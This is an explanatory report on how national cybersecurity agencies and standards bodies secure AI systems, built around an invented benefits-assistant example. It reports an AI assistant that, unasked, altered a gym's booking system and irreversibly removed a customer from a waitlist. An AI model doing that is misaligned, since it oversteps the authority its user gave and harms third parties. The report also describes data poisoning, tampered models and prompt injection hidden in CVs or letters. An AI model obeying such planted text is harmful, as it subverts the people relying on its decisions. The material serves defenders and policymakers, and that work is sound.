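# How National Cybersecurity Agencies Monitor and Certify the Security of AI Systems

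## What can be attacked in an AI system, and which bodies do the work

A national cybersecurity agency is the state body that protects a country's computer systems from attack. In recent years these agencies have begun to protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. They write security requirements for AI systems, have laboratories test them, issue or oversee certificates, watch for new weaknesses and help when an attack succeeds. In November 2023 the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an early set of shared guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on these guidelines with 13 voluntary principles that cover AI systems from design to disposal.

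### The parts of an AI system

The core of an AI system is a model, a program that turns an input into a prediction, a text or a decision. Developers train the model on a large collection of examples, called the training data, instead of writing its rules line by line. The training procedure adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. A large language model is trained on text and predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it.

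An AI system includes the ordinary software around the model, such as web pages, databases and log files. Many systems also give the model tools, which are functions it can call, such as a database search or an outgoing email, and permissions, which determine what those tools may access. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through such tools rather than only producing text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also treats the surrounding infrastructure as part of the system, because the damage an attack does can depend on that infrastructure as well as on the model.

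In this invented example, a software company sells a benefits assistant to town halls. A resident applying for housing support submits payslips, a doctor's note and a letter from the landlord. The assistant turns the scans into text, looks up the applicant's record and recommends granting the claim, refusing it or asking for more evidence. A caseworker makes the decision. The company rents access to the language model from a developer, which runs the model on its own servers. The company also fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on old case files from several town halls.

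The UK government's Code requires everyone who builds, runs or supplies data to an AI system to keep an inventory of assets and of the connections between them. For the benefits assistant it might look like this:

| Asset | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Original training data of the language model | Model developer |
| Language model and its weights | Model developer |
| Old case files for fine-tuning | Town halls supplied them; the vendor holds copies |
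| Text-recognition model that reads the scans | Vendor, which downloaded it from a public library |
| Standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) | Vendor |
| Upload page, database connections and other software | Vendor |
| Applicants' records | Town hall |
| Incoming letters | Town hall stores them; outsiders write them |
| Tools for looking up records and filing recommendations | Vendor builds them; the town hall grants the permissions |
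| Logs of what the assistant read and did | Vendor, with copies for the town hall if the contract provides for it |

No single party controls the whole system. The town hall is accountable to the applicant but cannot inspect the training data, and the model developer may not know that the town hall exists. Under the Code, the model developer and the vendor are both Developers, because the term covers anyone who creates or adapts a model or system. The town hall is a System Operator and also a Data Custodian for its own files, and the caseworkers are End-users. The applicants don't fit well into any category. They do not use the assistant, and the remaining category, Affected Entities, is defined as those "not directly affected" by an AI system's decisions, which would exclude the applicants even though they have the most to lose.

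European law has fewer terms for the same parties. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard of May 2026, takes two of these terms from the European Union's AI Act. The vendor is the provider because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the town hall is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

### The main attack on each part

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Suppose somebody slipped doctored files into the old cases, in which every application that names a certain landlord is awarded a grant. The assistant could learn to favour that landlord's tenants. CEN-CENELEC's draft also applies the term to data that a system looks up while it is running. Poisoning is hard to notice, and the UK government expects it to be discovered after training,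 if at all. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found the greatest overall risk in training data, because a weakness that enters there can spread to every deployment of the model.

A buyer can receive a tampered model even if they do no training themselves. Someone in the supply chain can alter the model's weights, or hide code in the model file so that it runs when the buyer's software loads the file. A tampered copy of the assistant's text-recognition model might read every letter correctly except those that carry a particular mark, so a normal acceptance test would not reveal the tampering. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations grow more exposed to such tampering as they rely more on models that others have trained.

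Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model produce the wrong output, without changing the model itself. The textbook case is a stop sign with small changes that cause a car's vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign. For the assistant, an equivalent would be a scanned payslip altered so that the text-recognition model extracts a different amount from the one a person would read.

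Attackers can steal the model or the data it was trained on. They may copy the model's files, or send it many questions and reconstruct its behaviour from the answers. A model can also reveal its training data. After fine-tuning on old cases, for example, the assistant might repeat a former applicant's diagnosis to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even if cryptography keeps the data secret throughout training, someone who only queries the finished model may be able to extract information about that data.

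Prompt injection exploits the way language models take in text. In the direct form, a user types instructions that make the system act against its purpose. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in something the system will read later, without using the system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article by David C from December 2025, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells the model in a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview. The benefits assistant is exposed to the same kind of attack because it reads letters from strangers.

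How much damage an injection does depends on the AI system's tools and permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other agencies from four more countries, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show these actions as the work of a trusted agent, so the organisation detects the attack late. An attacker would gain much less from a benefits assistant that can only file a recommendation than from one that can also change bank details.

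### Why a patch rarely removes these weaknesses, and where patches still matter

An ordinary software vulnerability is usually a mistake in the code. The maker fixes it by releasing a new version (a patch), which removes the flaw for users who install it. David C explains why prompt injection is different by comparing it with SQL injection, an attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the text as a command.

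A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the vendor's instructions and the applicant's letter as one run of text, and only predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the letter as data or train the model to prioritize instructions from the right source, and both make a successful attack less likely. They can also screen for suspicious phrases, but this is weaker because an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. David C concludes that the problem may never be completely fixed, and advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

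The difficulty extends beyond language models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used machine-learning methods lack the security proofs that some cryptographic algorithms have, and some theoretical results limit how well common defences can work. Developers therefore adopt defences that seem to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them. Alhajjar and colleagues identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and judged many of them only partly patchable, because they come from the data and the learning process rather than from coding errors. They recommend managing these weaknesses as structural risks, through design limits and monitoring.

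David C takes one design limit from an online exchange between two software developers: while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An applicant may not open other residents' files, so the assistant should not be able to open them while it reads that applicant's letter. But this rule does not stop a dishonest applicant from using the letter to get a favourable recommendation, because the assistant must still be able to make recommendations. The only safeguard against that is the caseworker's own reading of the letter, which protects little if the caseworker has come to approve whatever appears on the screen.

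Ordinary patching is still urgent. In June 2026, *Langflow flaw* (Sandle, 2026) reported that the file-upload function in Langflow, a popular tool for building language-model applications, let an attacker write files anywhere on the target system. This kind of mistake is much older than language models. Other language-model software appears to have similar long-known kinds of flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among packages that focus on language models, the most common weaknesses were code injection, with 24 occurrences, then command injection and the unsafe loading of untrusted data, with 22 each. The study found no coding weakness unique to language models.

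That result does not contradict the RAND study, because the two measure different things. Advisories mostly record mistakes in the software around a model, and a classification of coding mistakes has no natural category for a model that follows the wrong instructions. Advisories also count flaws, whether or not they have led to a breach. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reports that the exploitation of vulnerabilities accounted for 60.4% of unauthorised access in 2025. That figure covers computer systems of every kind, so it shows attackers' general habits rather than how they get into AI systems in particular. ENISA also found that public administration was the most affected sector, at 31.8%.

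Official texts differ in how they separate AI-specific security from conventional security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want organisations to handle AI security inside their existing cybersecurity frameworks because, they say, AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". The UK government thought AI different enough to need its own Code, but wrote it as an addendum to a general software code. CEN-CENELEC's draft covers only what is specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. Someone who checked the benefits assistant against that draft alone could examine the model carefully and still miss a security hole in the upload page.

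### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and agents that overstep

Official documents often group together several matters that call for different responses. NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until January 2026, distinguishes between securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that others carry out with AI. Using AI for defence is an ordinary part of security work and is not discussed further here. Attacks on AI systems are easy to confuse with attacks that use AI. The draft has no separate category for harm caused by an AI agent that nobody attacked.

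The attacks on the benefits assistant described above are all attacks on an AI system, in which the system itself is the target. Security requirements, tests and certificates deal mainly with attacks of this kind.

In an attack made with AI, the attacker uses an AI system as a tool, and the victim may own no AI at all. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who in February 2026 used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login step. The remedies are old ones, better passwords and a second login step, and certifying the town hall's assistant would not have protected those victims. In a June 2026 case, attackers had a group of AI agents test malicious code against various security products to find out what would escape detection. Such attacks matter to agencies mainly when they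 examine the most capable models before release, to learn what attackers could do with them, and when they warn defenders about faster attacks.

Some AI security incidents involve no attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. The user had not approved these methods. The agency calls this specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as it is worded but in a way that goes against its intention.

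Whether such an event is a security incident is open to dispute. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", and the gym case involved none. The draft's definition of an incident mentions no attacker, but it covers events that compromise, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets, and the damage in this case was to the gym's system. To the gym, an unauthorised change to its bookings looks much like an intrusion. The causes can also be hard to tell apart afterwards. If the benefits assistant altered a record it should have left alone, an investigator would have to search the letters for a hidden instruction before concluding that the agent had acted on its own. Incident response teams have to consider whether such events count whenever they decide which reports to accept.

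### The bodies that do the work

The vendor of the benefits assistant could deal with seven kinds of body. A standards body brings companies, officials and researchers together to agree on written requirements and how to check that they are met. CEN and CENELEC do this for Europe, and their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of more than thirty countries. A testing laboratory examines the assistant against the agreed requirements and reports its findings. A certification body reviews those findings and issues a certificate if it decides that the assistant meets the requirements. Because the vendor usually pays for both services, buyers need a reason to trust them. An accreditation body confirms that laboratories and certification bodies are competent and impartial, but it does not examine the assistant itself.

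Other bodies become involved once town halls are using the product. A market surveillance authority checks products already on sale and can order a seller to correct or withdraw one that breaks the law. An incident response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, receives reports of security incidents, warns others who may have the same problem and coordinates the response. The national cybersecurity agency publishes guidance and warnings for the whole country. In many countries it also houses the incident response team, and in some it certifies products or enforces security law.

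## Deciding which agency is responsible

A government first has to decide who will write security requirements for AI systems and who will test the systems. It can give this work to its existing cybersecurity agency, an intelligence agency or a separate AI institute, or split it among several bodies. The United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom all split it, in different ways. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia each rely mainly on one agency.

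The choice of agency also determines what happens when a company ignores advice. Many of the agencies described here can only advise. Some can demand information or inspect a system, and a few can fine the system's maker or remove the system from the market.

### What speaks for each option

A cybersecurity agency already has an incident desk, warning lists and contacts in hospitals, utilities and local governments. Many flaws in AI systems are ordinary software flaws, which it handles every day. If it is also responsible for AI, victims can report any incident to the same place, even if they can't tell a prompt injection from a stolen password. But such an agency often has few people who can analyze an AI model in depth, and its AI work competes with ransomware and its other work for the same budget.

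An intelligence agency may know which foreign groups are trying to steal model weights or poison training data, and its staff can handle classified evidence. But if the agency also breaks into other countries' computers, a company that reports an unpatched flaw has reason to wonder whether the agency will help fix the flaw or exploit it. The agency may also be unable to tell a vendor how it knows about a threat, and its legal remit may stop at military and government networks.

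A separate AI institute can recruit researchers who would not join a security service. Developers are more willing to give it access to unreleased models because it cannot punish them for what it finds, but this also means they can stop cooperating at any time. Such an institute concentrates on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models currently available, and is not set up to help a town hall whose AI assistant has started approving every claim from one landlord's tenants.

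Splitting the work lets each body handle the subjects it knows, and it can separate advice from punishment. A company will probably tell an adviser more about a breach if the adviser does not also set the fine. But somebody has to decide which body takes each case, and cases involving AI often fall under more than one body's remit.

### United States

The United States divides the work among at least four bodies. Three of them have "super intelligence" in their names because that is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

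The Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC), originally called the AI Security Center, is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the centre was to bring together the NSA's AI security work and become the focal point for evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Its current page, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, limits its mission to national security systems and the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the military). Local governments can read the centre's advice but are outside its mission. The page describes AI security as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which roughly covers poisoning, manipulated behaviour and leaked data. A 2022 presidential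 memorandum allowed the NSA to issue binding directives to operators of national security systems.

The Commerce Department's AI body has had three names. The government announced the institute in November 2023, placed it inside NIST and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. A March presentation by NIST (2026) still used that name and listed the secure deployment of American AI and its spread through the economy among the centre's aims. The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

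NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign systems. The page lists no power to compel developers. CAISSI is also supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That may help it win the companies' trust, but a foreign agency using its evaluation of an American model would have to consider that CAISSI also promotes such models.

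The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, comes closest to a general cybersecurity agency. CISA (2025) describes itself as the nation's cyber defence agency and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect a product, as it did in 2024 with remote-access devices made by Ivanti. Its power over private companies is much narrower. It relies on them to share what they know under a 2015 law. As of early November, that law was set to expire on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*).

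Axios's *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. Other agencies had early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, but CISA did not. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. Much of this account comes from former officials and unnamed sources, and CISA did not respond to Axios's request for comment. According to the article, some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts.

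CISA's staffing has begun to recover. *CISA head says agency must change quickly to prevent the 'worst that could happen'* (Smalley, 2026) reported in September that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, after the Homeland Security secretary had promised in June to refill about 600 posts. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported in June that officials were considering letting CISA use Mythos to scan federal networks. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported that the agency had also scaled back its help to infrastructure operators by 19 November, when a Senate committee was due to question Michael LoSapio, the Palantir security executive nominated to lead CISA.

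### The dispute over CISA and the task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), said that Clayton would lead it and that it would report to the president and the chief of staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as co-leader with Clayton. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities, so who does what is still undecided. The Justice Department has meanwhile set up its own AI task force, which Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes as the department's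 main link to the Force.

The members named in the two announcement reports include the vice president, the Treasury and defence secretaries and the head of the government's personnel office. Neither report names the Homeland Security secretary or anyone from CISA, though neither gives a full list. The day after the announcement, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA was absent. A month later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026), Geller found it still missing from public discussion of the Force. Experts quoted in that article warned that the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators, such as the companies that run power grids and water systems. The Force is supposed to reach out to these operators, whose usual contact in the government has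 been CISA.

Other official documents do give CISA a part in AI security. In July the White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that receives reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates patches, and listed CISA among the agencies behind it, together with the Treasury and the Department of War. In October CISA joined SISC and CAISSI in issuing guidance on incidents during AI testing, according to the NSA (2026). These roles do not fully answer the critics, however. Axios, describing a draft plan for the clearinghouse in May, saw a step down for CISA, which until then had the central role in finding and warning about exploitable flaws. Helping to run the clearinghouse also does not give CISA a say in the group that will divide up the responsibilities.

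Pressure to enlarge CISA's role comes from outside the White House. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report recommending that the government treat the AI industry as critical infrastructure and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. Bennie Thompson, who is expected to chair the House Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, told Starks that Democrats would speed up hiring at CISA and make sure it can support the secure development and deployment of AI.

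### European Union

By law, the European Union's own institutions oversee the largest AI models and coordinate the work, while the 27 member states supervise products and handle incidents.

The European Commission describes ENISA's tasks as preparing certification schemes, helping member states with incidents when they ask, and serving as secretariat to the network of national incident response teams. ENISA does not enforce cybersecurity rules. A January 2026 proposal would add early alerts and vulnerability services to its tasks.

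The AI Office is part of the Commission and supervises general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the benefits assistant. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a model's developer, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's specific cybersecurity duty for models applies only to those with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, so a smaller model could support thousands of products without being subject to it.

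Market surveillance authorities in each country supervise the AI systems built on those models. The AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps public authorities decide on essential benefits. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, market surveillance authorities will be able to ask the vendor for its technical documentation and training data, order it to correct the product, and have the product withdrawn. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined too. Where they can't be, the vendor might be fined for a failure even if the town hall using the software had set careless permissions.

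Under NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important organisations, separate authorities can impose fines, but national incident response teams (CSIRTs) cannot. Each country decides whether the directive covers its local government. Countries must also pass national laws before the directive works fully, and the European Commission has decided to take Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for failing to notify it of theirs. A vendor selling across Europe may therefore find that the rules are still incomplete in some countries.

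### China

In China, several ministries have power over the same company. Since 1 January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI, Article 20. It commits the state to support AI research, build computing power and training data, and strengthen "risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). The article imposes no specific duty on companies and doesn't name an agency to carry out this work. Other rules assign that responsibility.

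China's industry ministry runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB). Under rules in force since September 2021, companies that make network products must report a vulnerability to the ministry's platform within two days of learning about it. The platform passes the report on to a police notification centre and to CNCERT, the national incident response team, so companies don't have to contact them separately. Critics outside China object that the rules give the state early knowledge of flaws, which it could use for attacks before a patch exists.

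CNCERT also monitors networks, but it has no power to punish. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, can inspect companies' network security on site or remotely. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content and data. Public generative AI services that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Administration. Those requirements would probably not apply to an assistant used only by caseworkers, because the rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public.

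The amended law also raised the maximum fine for operators of critical information infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million), and for other network operators from 100,000 to 2 million yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). In Geopolitechs' translation, the law lets the authorities stop sales of key network equipment that has not passed certification. It also allows fines for people who break the rules on security testing or on publishing vulnerabilities, which could make an independent researcher hesitate before warning the public. If activity abroad endangers China's cybersecurity and causes serious consequences, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments may freeze assets. The law assigns most of the fines to "the competent authorities", so a company still has to consult other rules to learn which ministry it is dealing with.

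### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom splits the work by task, and the three main bodies have almost no power to compel anyone on AI security. The NCSC gives technical advice and helps with nationally significant incidents. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but deals openly with companies and the public. This arrangement is meant to combine GCHQ's knowledge with a civilian agency's contacts, although people who distrust GCHQ may also distrust the NCSC despite its separate name.

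The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) makes policy and published the government's voluntary code for AI security. The split between DSIT and the NCSC seems to have worked here, since DSIT turned the NCSC's guidelines into policy. But vendors can ignore the code without breaking the law.

The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, tests frontier models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Developers give it access by agreement, and it cannot stop a release. In much of its security work, it examines what attackers could do with a model rather than whether a product built on that model resists attack, and it does not routinely check the products that town halls buy. The British body that could fine the benefits assistant's vendor is the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, though only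 if the case concerned personal data.

### Countries with one main agency

Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority writes national cybersecurity policy, sets the standards and checks compliance. In July 2026 it put its *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* out for public comment. They cover governance, defence, resilience and outside suppliers. Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA), part of the Prime Minister's Department, has published an *AI Systems Cyber Security Framework* for the public and private sectors. It covers data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft together with the rest of a system's security.

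With a single agency, a vendor knows whom to ask and is less likely to get conflicting answers, but it has fewer places to turn if the agency is wrong. An agency may be slow to notice that a requirement it wrote does not work, especially if it also reports on how well organisations comply. Its responsibilities can still overlap with those of other bodies. Saudi Arabia has a separate authority for data and AI policy, so a leak of training data there could concern both agencies.

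### How a bad split shows

Duplicate warnings are easy to spot. In early 2026, for example, China's NVDB and CNCERT each published warnings about OpenClaw, an AI agent. Two warnings do little harm if they agree and refer to each other. But if one agency tells users to update the software and another tells them to remove it, users have to choose which advice to follow.

Reports that no agency handles are harder to notice because nobody counts them. Suppose a researcher finds that a sentence hidden in a landlord's letter makes an AI assistant that reviews benefits claims recommend every claim. The national incident response team replies that this is not a code flaw and refers the researcher to the AI institute, which examines only frontier models. The data protection regulator finds no data leak. Each response is reasonable, but the problem remains unfixed. Several agencies may also require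 reports of the same incident. In the EU, one incident could require separate reports to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority. The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which ENISA would run.

An agency can also be formally responsible for a task but have no staff able to carry it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment covered many risks besides security, and because it relied on public information up to August 2026, it may have missed capable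 teams that work in secret. Still, its findings are consistent with what happened at CISA, which kept its mandate while losing a third of its staff.

To look for these faults before an attacker finds them, a government can send the same invented report to every body that might be responsible and record who accepts it, how long that takes and whether anyone there can reproduce the problem. If none accepts, the government should name an owner in writing. If one accepts but has to hire a consultant to understand the report, it lacks expertise, and another announcement about responsibilities will not fix that.

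The table below compares the bodies' powers over AI systems. It leaves out the Super Intelligence Force, whose announced tasks are to coordinate and report.

| Body | Demand information | Inspect or test | Fine | Block or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISC (NSA), US | National security systems only | By agreement outside those systems | No | National security systems only |
| CAISSI, US | No | By agreement | No | No |
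| CISA, US | Mainly from federal agencies | Federal civilian networks; others on request | No | Federal civilian agencies only |
| ENISA, EU | No | No | No | No |
| AI Office, EU | Yes, on general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National CSIRTs, EU | Receive mandatory reports | Can scan systems exposed to the internet | No | No |
| Market surveillance authorities, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes, under national rules | Yes |
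| Industry ministry (NVDB), China | Yes, including vulnerability reports | Yes, in its sector | Yes | Yes, in its sector |
| CNCERT, China | No | Monitors networks | No | No |
| Ministry of Public Security, China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration, China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NCSC, UK | No | By agreement | No | No |
| DSIT, UK | Not under its AI code | No | Not under its AI code | Not under its AI code |
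| AI Security Institute, UK | No | By agreement | No | No |

All of them can also advise.

### Who would handle the benefits assistant

The same product would fall under quite different authorities in an EU country and in the United Kingdom. The EU column below assumes that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have taken effect. In both places, the town hall remains responsible for the permissions it grants. Data protection regulators appear often because the assistant handles payslips and doctors' notes, and because EU and UK law both count an unauthorised change to personal data as a breach, even if no data is stolen.

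| Part or problem | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and its original training data | AI Office, with power to restrict the model | AI Security Institute, if it chooses to test the model and the developer agrees |
| Old case files used for fine-tuning | Data protection authority; market surveillance authority for poisoned data | Information Commissioner's Office; NCSC for advice on poisoning |
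| Text-recognition model from a public library | Market surveillance authority, as part of the vendor's product | NCSC advises; no body routinely inspects it |
| Flaw in the upload page | National CSIRT warns; market surveillance authority can order a correction | NCSC advises; Information Commissioner's Office if personal data is at risk |
| Hidden instructions in a letter | National CSIRT warns; market surveillance authority examines the product | NCSC warns; no regulator specifically for AI security |
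| Town hall's permissions and access controls | NIS2 authority, if the country includes local government | NCSC advises; Information Commissioner's Office for personal data |
| Assistant alters a record without any attacker | Data protection authority; market surveillance authority if the harm is serious | Information Commissioner's Office; otherwise no clear owner |

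## Writing the security requirements

Testers and certification bodies need written requirements to check an AI system against. Europe has two main texts. EN 304 223 is a finished, voluntary standard that developed from cybersecurity agencies' advice. CEN and CENELEC are still writing prEN 18282 (draft of May 2026), which is meant to show companies how to meet the cybersecurity rule in the EU's AI Act.

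### From agency advice to a European Standard

*Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* traces EN 304 223 back to the November 2023 guidelines, which the NCSC wrote with CISA. Its author, Hall, works for DSIT, which promoted the standard. The guidelines gave developers advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating AI systems, but they did not set requirements, so nobody could establish whether a company had complied.

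DSIT proposed to turn this advice into a code of practice and asked for views from 15 May to 9 August 2024. According to the UK government, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents could approve of a principle without having tried to apply it, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the requirements work. DSIT added an implementation guide in response to feedback.

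The Code of January 2025 arranged the advice into 13 principles with numbered provisions, and named the parties mainly responsible for most of them. It also added a final phase, disposal of data and models. The government planned from the start to submit the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, as the basis for a global standard.

ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. A European Standard needs wider agreement, so national standards bodies reviewed the text and voted on it between September and December. ETSI adopted the result as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. The national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. This deadline did not oblige any company to follow the standard.

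These steps raised the text's status but barely changed its wording. ETSI removed some British references and matched the Code's roles to those in the AI Act, so that a Developer can be a provider and a System Operator can be a deployer. It kept the Code's odd definition of Affected Entities. It also added a cross-reference for open-source models that leads to a clause on infrastructure that does not mention open source. These errors do little harm, but they suggest that few reviewers tried to apply the text to a real product.

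### What the standard requires in each phase

The Code defines "shall" as a requirement and "should" as a recommendation, as standards bodies do, and ETSI kept both words. A vendor that ignores a "shall" breaks no law, but it can't honestly claim to meet the standard. It can ignore a "should" and still make that claim. If a town hall writes the standard into a contract, every "shall" becomes an obligation to that customer.

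EN 304 223 has 72 provisions. The table counts a provision that contains both words under "shall".

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Staff awareness; designing for security; threats and risks; human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | Assets; infrastructure; supply chain; documentation; testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | Communication with End-users and Affected Entities | 4 | 1 |
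| Secure maintenance | Updates and patches; monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

In the design phase, organisations have to train their staff, analyse threats and limit what the AI system may do. Its permissions on other systems should be "only provided as required for functionality", so the benefits assistant would have no permission to change bank details. If a Developer can't remove a threat, it has to tell the System Operator, who has to tell the End-users. No vendor can rule out prompt injection, so the vendor would have to warn the town hall that a letter may contain hidden instructions to the assistant, and the town hall would have to warn its caseworkers.

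Human oversight is mostly recommended rather than required. But if the vendor counts the caseworker's review as a safeguard, it must build, verify and maintain technical measures that support that review. A screen that has a large "approve" button but doesn't show the original letter would probably not be enough.

The development phase has the most provisions. Developers must keep private training data out of the live system, so the old case files can't be stored on the server that runs the assistant. ETSI also requires companies to repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use, so the vendor can't rely on the test results published with its text-recognition model. Developers who supply model components to others must publish cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Developers must test security before release,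 but ETSI only recommends that they use independent testers.

At deployment, the town hall must tell its caseworkers how the assistant uses and stores their data, what its limits are and how it might fail. It must also tell them about security-relevant updates. Helping End-users and Affected Entities contain the effects of an incident is recommended rather than required.

The standard's requirements are weakest for maintenance. Developers must provide patches "where possible" and plan for cases where they cannot. System Operators must keep logs, but analysing them is only a recommendation, so a town hall could meet the standard without anyone reading its logs. Testing a major update as if it were a new model is also optional. Yet many weaknesses in AI models cannot be fully patched, so monitoring and repeated testing matter more than they do for ordinary software.

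When a system is retired, the vendor and the town hall must involve the Data Custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision does not mention the model's weights, which can retain traces of old case files after fine-tuning. A town hall that wants the vendor to delete the fine-tuned model too should say so in the contract.

### The draft written for the AI Act

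Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it throughout their lifecycle (Future of Life Institute, *Article 15*). Paragraph 5, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Model poisoning means tampering with pre-trained components, such as the assistant's text-recognition model. Confidentiality attacks extract secrets such as training data.

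The article does not specify how much security is appropriate, so a vendor cannot learn from it which attacks to test for or how many may succeed. Finck (2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, and examines the difficulties of applying them in light of machine-learning research. Standards writers must turn the legal wording into instructions that an engineer can follow.

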